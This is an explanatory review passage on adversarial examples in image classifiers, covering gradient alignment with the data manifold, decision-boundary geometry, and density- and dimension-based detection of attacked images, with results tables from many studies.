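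On ImageNet, by contrast, the gradients of four ordinary networks lean towards the data more than a random direction would. The first 400 components hold 90% of the variation, and between 1.1% and 2.1% of each network's squared gradient length lies there, compared with less than 0.3% for a random direction. About 98% still lies outside these main components.

To test whether the direction matters, Li and colleagues changed the training images. They projected them onto the first 800 or 300 components, and in some runs added strong noise along the next ten. The test images stayed unaltered. These are the results for the DenseNet, with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, for comparison:

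| Training | Test error | Gradient share in first 300 components | Average gradient length | Average $L_2$ perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.92% | 4.0% | 0.248 | 0.090 |
| 800 components | 6.97% | 24.4% | 0.123 | 0.160 |
| 800 components, noise | 8.82% | 46.0% | 0.140 | 0.208 |
| 300 components | 11.71% | 71.3% | 0.075 | 0.256 |
| 300 components, noise | 16.53% | 94.2% | 0.060 | 0.308 |
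| TRADES | 21.22% | 41.6% | 0.009 | 0.664 |

Removing fine detail from the training images turned the gradient towards the data and more than tripled the perturbation needed to fool the network. In most rows the gradient also got shorter, which would by itself make the network harder to attack. In the two 800-component rows, however, adding noise made the gradient slightly longer, and the network still became harder to attack. Direction does not fully explain robustness, though. The TRADES network's gradient was less aligned with the data than in the last three projected versions, yet the network withstood perturbations at least twice as large, probably because its gradient was so short.

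*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason why small variations matter. Wing length separates most birds from insects, but a hummingbird's wings may be shorter than a large insect's, so a classifier also needs to check for a beak. Wing length stands for a feature with high variance and the beak for one with low variance. Gradient descent learns low-variance features slowly, because high-variance ones limit its step size. If one feature's standard deviation is a hundredth of another's, the loss is roughly 10,000 times less curved in the first feature's direction, and learning it takes about 10,000 times as many steps. If training stops early, the boundary may classify every training example correctly and still pass very close to some of them.

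Haldar and colleagues found that networks became more robust with much longer training or with second-order optimisers, which correct for curvature. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that gradients turn away from the data as training goes on. Both could be right, since the distance to the boundary can increase even as the gradient turns further from the data. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network and is used in many image classifiers, reduced the benefit of longer training.

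In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of the gradient lies in the tangent space, the set of directions along the manifold at each image. They computed this space using the rebuilding half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and rebuilds it. Unlike PCA, this method doesn't replace a curved manifold with a flat one. On generated digits with 1,024 pixels and a known 10-dimensional manifold, about 10% of the gradient's squared length lay in the tangent space, compared with 1% for a random direction. The share was above chance on all six datasets, including a version of CIFAR-10.

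That result may depend on the autoencoder. Bordt and colleagues trained their classifiers on generated or reconstructed images, which lose much of the fine detail that a network could learn from. Li and colleagues' projected images lost this detail too, and the gradients in their experiments also turned towards the data.

Bordt and colleagues saw the same rise and fall during training, starting from chance level. They also proved that good accuracy does not guarantee a gradient that follows the data, because a classifier with no test errors can have a gradient that lies along the manifold for about half the data and perpendicular to it for the other half.

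### How adversarial training turns the gradient

Adversarial training shifts the gradient towards the data in all these measurements. On Bordt and colleagues' digits, the share of the gradient's squared length in the tangent space rose from about 10% to 46%, and the late decline disappeared. On ImageNet, two adversarially trained networks had about 15% of their squared gradient in the first 400 components, roughly seven times the highest share among the ordinary networks. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) measured how far adversarial examples lay from their reconstructions by a generative model. On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance was smaller for examples made for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, and training with a larger budget reduced it further. Kim and colleagues suggest that adversarial training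 removes a tilt in the decision boundary along low-variance directions.

An ordinary network's input gradient looks like noise when plotted as an image, whereas a robust network's often shows the outline of the object. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute this to off-manifold robustness, meaning that the output changes less under noise perpendicular to the data manifold than under noise along it. For very small Gaussian noise, the average squared change in the output is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. If the noise is restricted to the perpendicular directions, the change depends only on the perpendicular part of the gradient. Off-manifold robustness is therefore equivalent to having a gradient along the manifold.

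It is less obvious why robust training should produce this property, since the usual methods penalise sensitivity in all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues point to what happens when one adds a penalty on the gradient's length to the ordinary loss:

$$\text{loss} + \lambda \|\nabla_{\text{on}} f\|^2 + \lambda \|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2.$$

The network needs some gradient along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so shrinking that part lowers accuracy. The part perpendicular to the manifold can shrink without lowering accuracy, at least if off-manifold detail carries no information about the label. This argument is offered without proof.

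Srinivas and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the argument well. With little or no robust training, networks were more sensitive to random perturbations off the estimated manifold than to equally large ones along it, which agrees with the below-chance shares in Li and colleagues' data. As robust training got stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Beyond a certain point, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply. At an intermediate strength of robust training, networks were both accurate and robust off the manifold, and their gradients most resembled those of a diffusion model's log-density. The pattern was similar for three training methods.

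The link also seems to work in reverse. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Ganz and colleagues in which training networks to have perceptually aligned gradients made them more robust. It also describes a drawback of robustness, which is that more robust networks generally give more recognisable gradients to attackers trying to reconstruct private training data.

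*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* compares the main directions of natural images with those of the inputs that a network assigns to a class. The two sets of directions aligned no better than chance for ordinary networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones.

Srinivas and colleagues also argue that the best possible classifier's gradient lies along the manifold, specifically along the part that carries information about the label. Their proof assumes that each class's density varies only along one shared manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's parallel squares violate that assumption. The most robust boundary there runs halfway between the squares, and the classifier's gradient is perpendicular to both. A gradient that points off the data makes a classifier fragile only if the boundary in that direction is much closer than the other class.

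## How close the decision boundary runs to the data

A classifier can separate two classes almost perfectly and still have a boundary that passes very close to nearly every example. Tanay and Griffin explained how this happens for linear classifiers, whose boundary is flat. They start from the nearest-centroid classifier, which averages the training images of each class and gives a new image the label of the closer average. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at right angles to the line that joins them. For any other linear classifier, they call the angle $\delta$ between its weight vector and that line the deviation angle.

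If the averages are a distance $D$ apart and the boundary still passes halfway between them, each average lies

$$\frac{D}{2}\cos\delta$$

from the boundary. The distance is greatest when $\delta = 0$ and shrinks to nothing as $\delta$ approaches 90°.

### Tilting a flat boundary

A boundary can tilt a long way without causing many mistakes, as long as it tilts along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose each example has two features. The feature $u$ averages $-1$ in one class and $+1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The feature $v$ averages 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.001, so it carries no information about the class. The nearest-centroid classifier looks only at the sign of $u$. A tilted classifier might look at the sign of $u + 100v$ instead:

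| | Sign of $u$ | Sign of $u + 100v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation angle | 0° | 89.4° |
| Error rate | 0.04% | 0.08% |
| Distance from a class average to the boundary | 1 | 0.01 |

In natural data, $100v$ has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so it rarely outweighs $u$. A test on 10,000 examples would find about four errors for one classifier and eight for the other. But the tilted boundary is 100 times closer to the average example at $(1, 0)$, and an attacker can reach it by lowering $v$ by only 0.01. That is ten standard deviations of $v$, so the altered example is far outside the data distribution.

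The less $v$ varies, the less the tilt reduces accuracy, and if $v$ is constant the tilt doesn't reduce it at all. In Tanay and Griffin's example, a Gaussian cloud of data has a variance of 1 in one direction and $10^{-6}$ in another. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the predicted label of only 0.2% of the points but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

### Overfitting and regularisation

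The untrained-weights theorem gives one reason why training would produce a tilt in directions with no variance. For directions with a little variance, Tanay and Griffin propose overfitting as the reason. They tested this idea on their images with a random left half and a plain black or white right half.

On those images, a linear support vector machine finds the nearest-centroid boundary and has no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. No classifier can do better than chance on the noise images, so the lowest achievable error rate is 2.5%.

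With regularisation, which favours small weights over a perfect fit, the support vector machine left most of the noise images misclassified, and its deviation angle was only 3°. Without regularisation, it fitted every training image, including the noise, and the deviation angle rose to 87°. By the cosine formula, this puts the boundary about 20 times closer to the class averages. The adversarial perturbations became barely visible and looked like static, much like those that fool deep networks, even though the classifier was linear.

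The result was similar for real digits. On the 3s and 7s of MNIST, the deviation angle rose from 4° with the strongest of seven levels of regularisation to 83° with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level, so some of the tilt was useful and the rest only improved the fit to the training images. With weak regularisation, the weights shifted towards low-variance directions but never into directions with no variance, which cannot improve the fit.

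Regularisation limited the tilt only when it acted on the pixel values. When Tanay and Griffin normalised each pixel before training, the support vector machine had a test error of 1.2% but a deviation angle of 86°. When they whitened the data, which rescales every principal component to the same variance, the error was 1.5% and a perturbation of about $10^{-18}$ could change the label. Rounding errors in nearly constant directions contributed to that figure, but the example still helps explain why penalising a deep network's weights does not make it robust. Most of those weights act on internal features, where a small weight can correspond to a steep slope in pixel space.

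Tanay and Griffin conjecture that deep networks overfit in the same way. If overfitting were the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, longer training should make networks more fragile. But in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence*, Haldar and colleagues found that longer training made networks less fragile, and they blame incomplete training.

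### The dimpled manifold model

The decision boundaries of deep networks are curved, so they can do more than tilt. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel propose in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that training shapes the boundary in two phases. We can picture the data manifold as a horizontal sheet with red and blue examples scattered over it. The network labels everything above the boundary red and everything below it blue.

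1. **Clinging.** Suppose the boundary starts well above the sheet, so that the network labels every example blue. The red examples are wrong, and each training step pushes the boundary down towards them. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, the blue examples push it up. Within a few passes through the data, it lies close to the whole sheet.
2. **Dimpling.** The boundary then bends slightly, dipping below the red examples and rising above the blue ones. Shallow dents are enough, because the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction.

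An attacker can therefore change an example's label by moving it a short way up or down through the nearest dent. In this model, the perturbation doesn't resemble the other class because the other class lies sideways, along the sheet.

Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in a small network trained on points in a plane within a three-dimensional cube. Because the plane was at height 0.5 rather than 0, training could change the weights on the height, whereas it can't change the perpendicular weights in the untrained-weights theorem. For CIFAR-10, they tracked the average distance from the test images to the decision boundary of a standard deep network, ResNet-50. The distance fell quickly in the first few training passes and then fluctuated. This fits the model only loosely, because the distance was small even before training and an average can't show whether the boundary has dents.

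They also compared attacks along the manifold with attacks away from it. For each image collection, they trained an autoencoder and used it to estimate the directions along the manifold at each image. They then ran PGD three times: without restrictions, with every step projected onto those directions, and with every step projected away from them. Each attack stopped as soon as the label changed. These are the average $L_2$ distances that Shamir and colleagues report, with two ratios for comparison:

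| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated manifold dimension | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Attack away from the manifold | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Attack along the manifold | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| Along the manifold ÷ unrestricted | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Same ratio for a random gradient | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

Restricting the attack to directions off the manifold barely lengthened the perturbation, whereas restricting it to directions along the manifold made the perturbation roughly four to six times as long. However, a gradient with no relation to the data would produce a similar gap. If the boundary is flat nearby, restricting an attack to $k$ of $n$ dimensions multiplies the perturbation's length by the ratio of the gradient's full length to the length of its component in those dimensions. For a random gradient, that ratio is about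 $\sqrt{n/k}$, shown in the last row of the table. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where perturbations along the manifold were longer than they would be with a random gradient. In Li and colleagues' work, gradients also leaned away from the data on CIFAR-10 and towards the data on ImageNet.

Shamir and colleagues also report that the on-manifold part of an unrestricted perturbation produced only 2% to 8% of the perturbation's effect on the scores. For a nearly linear score, that share should match the part's share of the perturbation's squared length, which was about 3% to 7%. The small effect is therefore not evidence separate from the part's short length. The estimated manifold is also crude, since CIFAR-10 images lay an average distance of 7.88 from their reconstructions, about 26 times as far as the unrestricted attack had to move them.

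Attacks along the manifold added a loop to a 7 to make it a 9, or recoloured an aeroplane to look like a bird, while attacks away from it added what looked like noise. Some of the on-manifold changes may alter the correct label, in which case the resulting images are not adversarial examples.

Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on YouTube, disagreed with the model in a 2021 video also titled *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. He discussed a "stretchy feature model" as an alternative and published code for his own replication. The revised version of the paper does not cite the video.

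### Why random noise seldom finds the boundary

In high dimensions, random noise rarely crosses the boundary, even though the boundary is close, because only a small component of a random step points towards it. In the two-feature example, random noise would often cross, because half of all directions lead towards the boundary and most of those have a large vertical component.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make this exact for a flat boundary. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $n$ dimensions has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. Its component in any single direction, including the direction of the boundary, has a standard deviation of just $\sigma$. Noise crosses a boundary at distance $d$ only if that one component exceeds $d$, so the error rate $\mu$ determines the distance:

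$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. An error rate of 1% gives $d = 2.33\sigma$. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 dimensions, the noise has a length of about $55\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a classifier could be right on 99% of noisy images 5.5 away from the original and still have an error only 0.23 away. Even an error rate of one in a million would put the boundary at just $4.75\sigma$.

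The formula also fits the early MNIST results. Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial perturbations about 1.7 long, which is 17 times the standard deviation of the noise they tried. A flat boundary at that distance would produce an error about once in $10^{64}$ tries, and two of the networks made no mistakes on the noisy digits.

Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its boundary was further away than predicted.

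In one example, adding noise with a length of about 31 to an image of a panda made an ImageNet network label it a miniature poodle one time in a thousand. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the poodle boundary, and PGD found an image misclassified as a poodle at 0.189. On a two-dimensional slice through the original image and the two misclassified images, both errors lay in the same connected region. An attack free to choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024, so the error rate in noise for one class does not give the distance to the nearest error of any class.

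The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a stronger result for the noisy images themselves, whatever the shape of the boundary. If the classifier errs on a share $\mu$ of noisy copies, with $\mu$ below one half, at least half of all the copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This is the largest possible median distance, and a flat boundary achieves it. A classifier can raise this limit only by making fewer errors in noise. The five networks Ford and colleagues measured were close to the limit.

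Given how often the network fails in noise, the short distance to the boundary is unsurprising, but why the network fails in noise at all remains open. Failures can persist even after training on noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of up to $\sigma = 0.15$ got 99.9% of its training images right but only 77.5% of test images with the same noise. Robustness to noise and robustness to attacks also do not always improve together. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks without generalising better in noise, which Ford and colleagues attribute to a boundary that is far from flat.

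The link is useful for testing defences because measuring accuracy in noise does not require gradients. Several published defences that only masked their gradients did not improve accuracy in noise.

### Mapping the boundary around photographs

Whether adversarial examples occupy small or large regions was still unsettled when the survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) appeared. An ordinary attack can't settle it, since it returns a single point. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, instead searched for many short ways across the boundary from the same image:

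1. Find the shortest perturbation that changes the label.
2. Find the shortest one at right angles to it.
3. Repeat, keeping each new perturbation at right angles to all the earlier ones, up to 50.

The experiments used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. They mainly compare two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. The search found all 50 directions for every image. Each search only approximates the shortest perturbation, so the boundary may be closer than measured.

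The table gives the accuracy that would remain if an attacker could use only the first or only the tenth direction found for each image:

| Perturbation length ($L_2$) | Ordinary, first | Ordinary, tenth | Adversarially trained, first | Adversarially trained, tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |

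An attacker who could not use the nine best directions could still fool the ordinary network on most images with a perturbation of 0.25. For that network, perturbations became noticeable to the eye only beyond about the fiftieth direction.

To locate the boundary between these directions, Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random combinations of them in each subspace and measured the distance to the boundary along each one. The distance grew smoothly as they added dimensions, mostly over the first few. The exceptions were cases where the boundary was much further away between two directions than along either. A larger network gave similar results, and the training method mattered far more than the architecture.

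A single flat boundary could not produce this pattern. The shortest perturbation is perpendicular to such a boundary, so moving at right angles to that perturbation never reaches the boundary. With ten classes, each image has nine other classes to cross into, so an exact search could find at most nine directions if the boundaries were flat. Pixel limits and an imperfect search might add a few more, but finding 50 for every image suggests that the boundary is curved.

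Paiton and colleagues measured how much the boundary curved at points around 50 of the images, on networks with smooth activation functions. At every point, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved much more within the subspaces the attack had found than within random ones. Ford and colleagues' formula, which assumes a flat boundary, may work so well because random noise mostly samples directions in which the boundary is nearly flat.

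Adversarial training flattened the boundary both near the images and midway between pairs of test images, but more so near the images. The 2020 survey cites an earlier result that also linked low curvature to robustness. The flattening fits poorly with the dimpled manifold model, in which adversarial training deepens the dents and the boundary has to turn more sharply around them. It doesn't refute the model, because a deep dent can have a flat bottom and Paiton and colleagues did not trace the boundary between neighbouring training examples.

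A path midway between two adversarial directions usually met the boundary at a similar distance, which is strong evidence against isolated pockets of error. Such a path would usually miss the errors if they were scattered in small pockets around a photograph. The evidence is incomplete, however. Paiton and colleagues left out sampled directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range, which removed up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images, and most of the sampled boundary points fell outside the valid range.

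Fifty dimensions are also less than 2% of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, so a region can be broad within those fifty and still be hard to hit with random noise. In the extreme case of the flat boundary, errors fill half the input space, but noise 24 times as long as the distance to the boundary reaches them only 1% of the time.

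## Measuring where attacked images lie

Nobody knows the true data distribution of photographs, so researchers use a stand-in to test whether attacked images leave it. Some estimate density inside the classifier under attack, others train a separate generative model, and in one study they generated their own images so that the manifold was known. Many report an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen natural one, which would be 50% for random guessing.

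### Density in the last hidden layer

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimated density in the classifier's last hidden layer, on the theory that each class forms a simpler shape there than in pixel space. If the network labels an image $x$ as class $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

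where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of hidden-layer values, $X_t$ is the set of training images of class $t$, and $\sigma$ sets how close two vectors must be to count as neighbours. The estimate is high if many training images of the predicted class have similar hidden-layer values.

They compared each attacked image with its original and with a copy that had a similar amount of random noise added. The table gives the share of attacked images that had the lower density. The JSMA attack changes a small number of influential pixels, and the version of the Carlini–Wagner attack used here also keeps the number of changed pixels low.

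| Attack | MNIST, against original | MNIST, against noise | CIFAR-10, against original | CIFAR-10, against noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.6% | 90.0% | 70.1% | 69.6% |
| Basic iterative, stopped at the boundary | 98.0% | 98.7% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Basic iterative, continued past it | 90.5% | 86.7% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| JSMA | 98.5% | 96.5% | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.4% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 90.4% |

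The comparison with noise shows that the drop in density is larger than the size of the perturbation alone would produce. On CIFAR-10, about three quarters of attacked images had lower density than their originals when the attack stopped just past the boundary, and nearly all did when it continued well beyond it.

Feinman and colleagues also measured uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and recording how much its output varied. Only 4% of the CIFAR-10 images well past the boundary had higher uncertainty than their originals. So the network's output was steady for images whose hidden-layer values were unusual. A detector that combined density and uncertainty had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN.

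Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the density measurement on CIFAR-10 and got the opposite result. For 80% of the test images, the closest adversarial example they found had a higher kernel density than the original, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector. They minimised $L_2$ distance, which on their undefended network gave an average perturbation of about 0.17, compared with 2.70 for the Carlini–Wagner examples in the table. They also used a more accurate network. These differences could explain the conflicting results. Whatever the explanation, adversarial examples do not always have lower hidden-layer density than the originals.

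### Likelihood under a generative model

A density estimate from inside the classifier depends on the very network that the attack manipulates. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, avoided this with PixelCNN, a separate generative model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole image:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

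They trained PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and attacked a separate classifier with a budget of eight brightness steps. To judge whether an image was unusual, they ranked its likelihood among those of the $N$ training images. If $T$ training images are no more likely than the new one, its p-value is $(T+1)/(N+1)$, so an image less likely than all 50,000 training images would get a p-value of about 0.00002. Unaltered test images had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should if PixelCNN has not memorised its training set.

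Every attack lowered the likelihoods, including attacks that made changes too faint to notice. But so did random noise:

| Change to the image (up to eight steps per value) | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Random noise | 87% |
| FGSM | 15% |
| DeepFool | 6% |
| Basic iterative method | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% |

Random noise was easier to detect with the p-values than DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner examples, because the noise changed the images more. An image can therefore be very unlikely under PixelCNN and still be easy to classify.

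Song and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because they come from a different distribution than the training data. Their likelihoods support the weaker claim that the examples lie outside the training distribution. The noise result is evidence against the stronger claim, because adding noise also moved images out of the distribution but lowered accuracy by only five percentage points. They attribute the difference to an inductive bias that many networks share, which means that whether a change causes errors depends on something besides low density.

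### Dimension instead of density

Two images can have equally many neighbours at equal average distances and still lie in very different surroundings. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, construct an example in which a natural point and an adversarial one have the same kernel density. They propose measuring how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance instead. If $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the distances to the $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is

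$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln \frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose the data lie on a line and a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. The LID estimate is 1.7, which is rough because it uses so few neighbours. If the point moves 3 units off the line, the distances become 3.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 5. The estimate rises to 4.2 because the distances are now much more alike, as they usually are in high-dimensional spaces. A move of only 0.3 units would leave the estimate at 1.7. LID therefore detects a step off the manifold only if the step is fairly long compared with the distances between data points.

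Ma and colleagues computed local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at every layer of a network, taking each image's neighbours from a batch of 100 natural images, and trained a simple classifier on the results. Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, its AUC ranged from 82.4% for FGSM to 99.8% for an iterative attack that continued past the boundary. Kernel density had an AUC between 64.9% and 98.7% on the same attacks. In the network's final layer, images with random noise had about the same LID as unaltered ones, so the difference in LID was specific to attacks.

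In the CIFAR-10 network, however, LID differed between attacked and natural images only in the fully connected layers near the output, not in the input pixels or the convolutional layers. Adversarial steps in pixel space are probably too short to affect the estimate, since 100 assorted photographs are all far apart. By the last layers, the network has amplified the perturbation enough to change its answer. A high LID there could mean that the image has left the data distribution, or only that the attack has pushed the network's internal values into an unusual combination.

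Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that LID did not work on adversarial examples made for a different network. This fits the second interpretation better, because if LID measured an image's distance from the data, it should not matter much which network was used to make the image.

### Images and captions in one space

Later work applies the same measures to vision-language models, which process images and text together. CLIP, the best known, turns images and captions into points, called embeddings, in a shared space, and can classify an image by choosing the class name with the closest embedding. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores images by LID, kernel density, average distance to the nearest embeddings of natural images, and Mahalanobis distance, which is distance from the mean relative to how much the data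 vary in each direction.

When an attack changed only the image, by up to eight brightness steps, the nearest-neighbour score for a version of CLIP had an AUC of 99.7% on ImageNet and 100% on CIFAR-10. The attacked embeddings also had more of their length in directions where natural embeddings have very little.

Results were much worse for some attacks on ALBEF, a model that encodes the image and the text separately and then fuses them. The nearest-neighbour AUC on ImageNet was 98.6% when the attack targeted the image embedding, but 51.9%, barely better than guessing, when it targeted the fused embedding. LID, which also used the fused embedding, reached 78.8%, and Mahalanobis distance reached 81.4%. On TCL, a similar model, the nearest-neighbour AUC for one collection of captioned photographs fell to 32.9%, so the attacked images usually scored as more ordinary than the natural ones.

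Both kinds of attack had the same pixel budget but targeted different layers. How much the target layer mattered depended on the images. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour score, computed from the image embedding, still had an AUC of 99.3% when the attack targeted the fused embedding. The theorem from Hasanebrahimi and colleagues does not explain such differences, because it assumes an attack that pushes the embeddings as far from the natural distribution as it can. Under that assumption, it is unsurprising that attacked embeddings end up further from the natural ones. The near-perfect scores are good evidence of what these attacks do to an embedding, but much weaker evidence of where the images lie in pixel space.

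### Images with a known manifold

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, generated their own data instead. Each 60 × 60 pixel image shows a curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. In SineNet, the version they analysed most, 1,200 random numbers define a smooth curve. The program marks 100 points along it, computes the correct label from those points, and draws the image. Since 100 points have 200 coordinates, the images lie on a manifold of at most 200 dimensions in a pixel space of 3,600.

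They trained a standard deep network on about 66 million of these pictures, never using the same one twice. An attacker can then change the pixels freely (a pixel attack) or change the numbers that define the curve (an on-manifold attack). An on-manifold attack always produces a genuine drawing, and the program can recompute its correct label.

| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
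| Ordinary | On-manifold, at its most damaging size | 94.8% |
| Ordinary | Pixel, $L_2$ budget 0.15 | 12.86% |
| With random pixel noise | Pixel, $L_2$ budget 0.15 | 92.84% |

Attacks that stayed on the manifold caused errors on about 5% of images, compared with 87% for pixel attacks. The on-manifold errors tended to occur on difficult images, where the curves almost touched or barely crossed and a tiny change would alter the correct answer. The pixel attack caused errors on easy and difficult images alike.

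Of the results in these studies, the last row comes closest to testing whether networks err *because* the input has left the data distribution. Adding noise in training spreads the data into the space around the manifold, so slightly altered images are no longer outside the training data. This removed 92% of the errors under the pixel attack. Training on noise had given Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network almost no protection, but their attack was far longer relative to the noise, at up to 28 standard deviations. The noise for the curves had a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel, and the attack had a total length of 0.15, or 1.9 standard deviations. If the boundary is roughly flat, a network only has to classify 97% of noisy copies of an image correctly to resist an attack of that length.

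This leaves some doubt about the cause. Training on noise also makes a network's scores change more slowly around each image, which would reduce errors whatever their original cause. The attacks that still succeeded after noise training got most of their effect from their off-manifold part, even though they now altered meaningful parts of the curve.

The data were also unusually favourable, with 66 million training pictures. Ordinary accuracy was 97.95% with 2 million pictures and only 89.35% with about 33,000. At 120 × 120 pixels, noise training was less effective for the same change per pixel, and accuracy under attack was 88.52%. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, because the volume around the manifold grows too fast to cover with examples.

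### The density implied by the classifier

An ordinary classifier also defines a kind of density, although nobody trains it to do so. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) introduced this interpretation. An energy-based model gives every input a number, its energy, and lower energy means higher probability. If $f_k(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $k$, the two energies are

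$$E(x,y) = -f_y(x), \qquad E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

The first describes the image together with its label, and the second describes the image alone. The implied density of the image is proportional to $e^{-E(x)}$, so it is high when any class has a high score. The usual training loss is the difference between the two:

$$L(x,y) = E(x,y) - E(x).$$

Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, use this identity to explain why untargeted and targeted attacks can move $E(x)$ in opposite directions. An untargeted attack raises the loss, which it can do by raising $E(x,y)$, lowering $E(x)$, or both. Lowering $E(x)$ makes the image more probable according to the classifier. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for some wrong label $t$, which pushes $E(x)$ up.

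They ran nine attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. PGD images had much lower energy than the originals, as Beadini and Masi (2023) had already reported, and the energy kept falling as the attack took more steps. Targeted PGD had the opposite effect. Examples from Carlini–Wagner and from Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, had energies that overlapped completely with those of natural images. So by this measure, whether adversarial examples are improbable depends on the attack.

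However, $E(x)$ is a poor guide to the density of the data. Suppose the correct class scores 8 and its only rival 2, so that $E(x)$ is about $-8$. One perturbation changes the scores to 5 and 20, and another changes them to $-10$ and 5. Both raise the loss to about 15. The first lowers the energy to $-20$, which multiplies the density implied by the energy by about 160,000. The second raises the energy to $-5$, which divides that density by about 20. Adding the same number to all of an image's scores lowers $E(x)$ by that number but leaves the class probabilities and the loss unchanged. Ordinary training therefore does nothing to make $E(x)$ match the density of the data.

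Mirza and colleagues say that PGD images are more likely only by the model's own measure, and they accept that such images lie off the data manifold. Their result is another form of overconfidence, since a strong untargeted attack raises some wrong class's score far above the scores natural images get. Among eight adversarially trained networks, the energy gap between natural and attacked images was generally smaller in those with higher robust accuracy, which ranged from 49% to 71%.

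*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes adversarial samples as low-density points that should have high energy. This is the goal of training an energy-based model. The PGD result is for a classifier without that training, so the two only appear to conflict.

### Detectors and purifiers as tests

If adversarial examples reliably lay in low-density regions, a defence with a good density estimate should be able to reject them, or repair them by moving them back towards the data. Such a defence is a demanding test of that premise, because an attacker who knows about it can look for examples that get past it.

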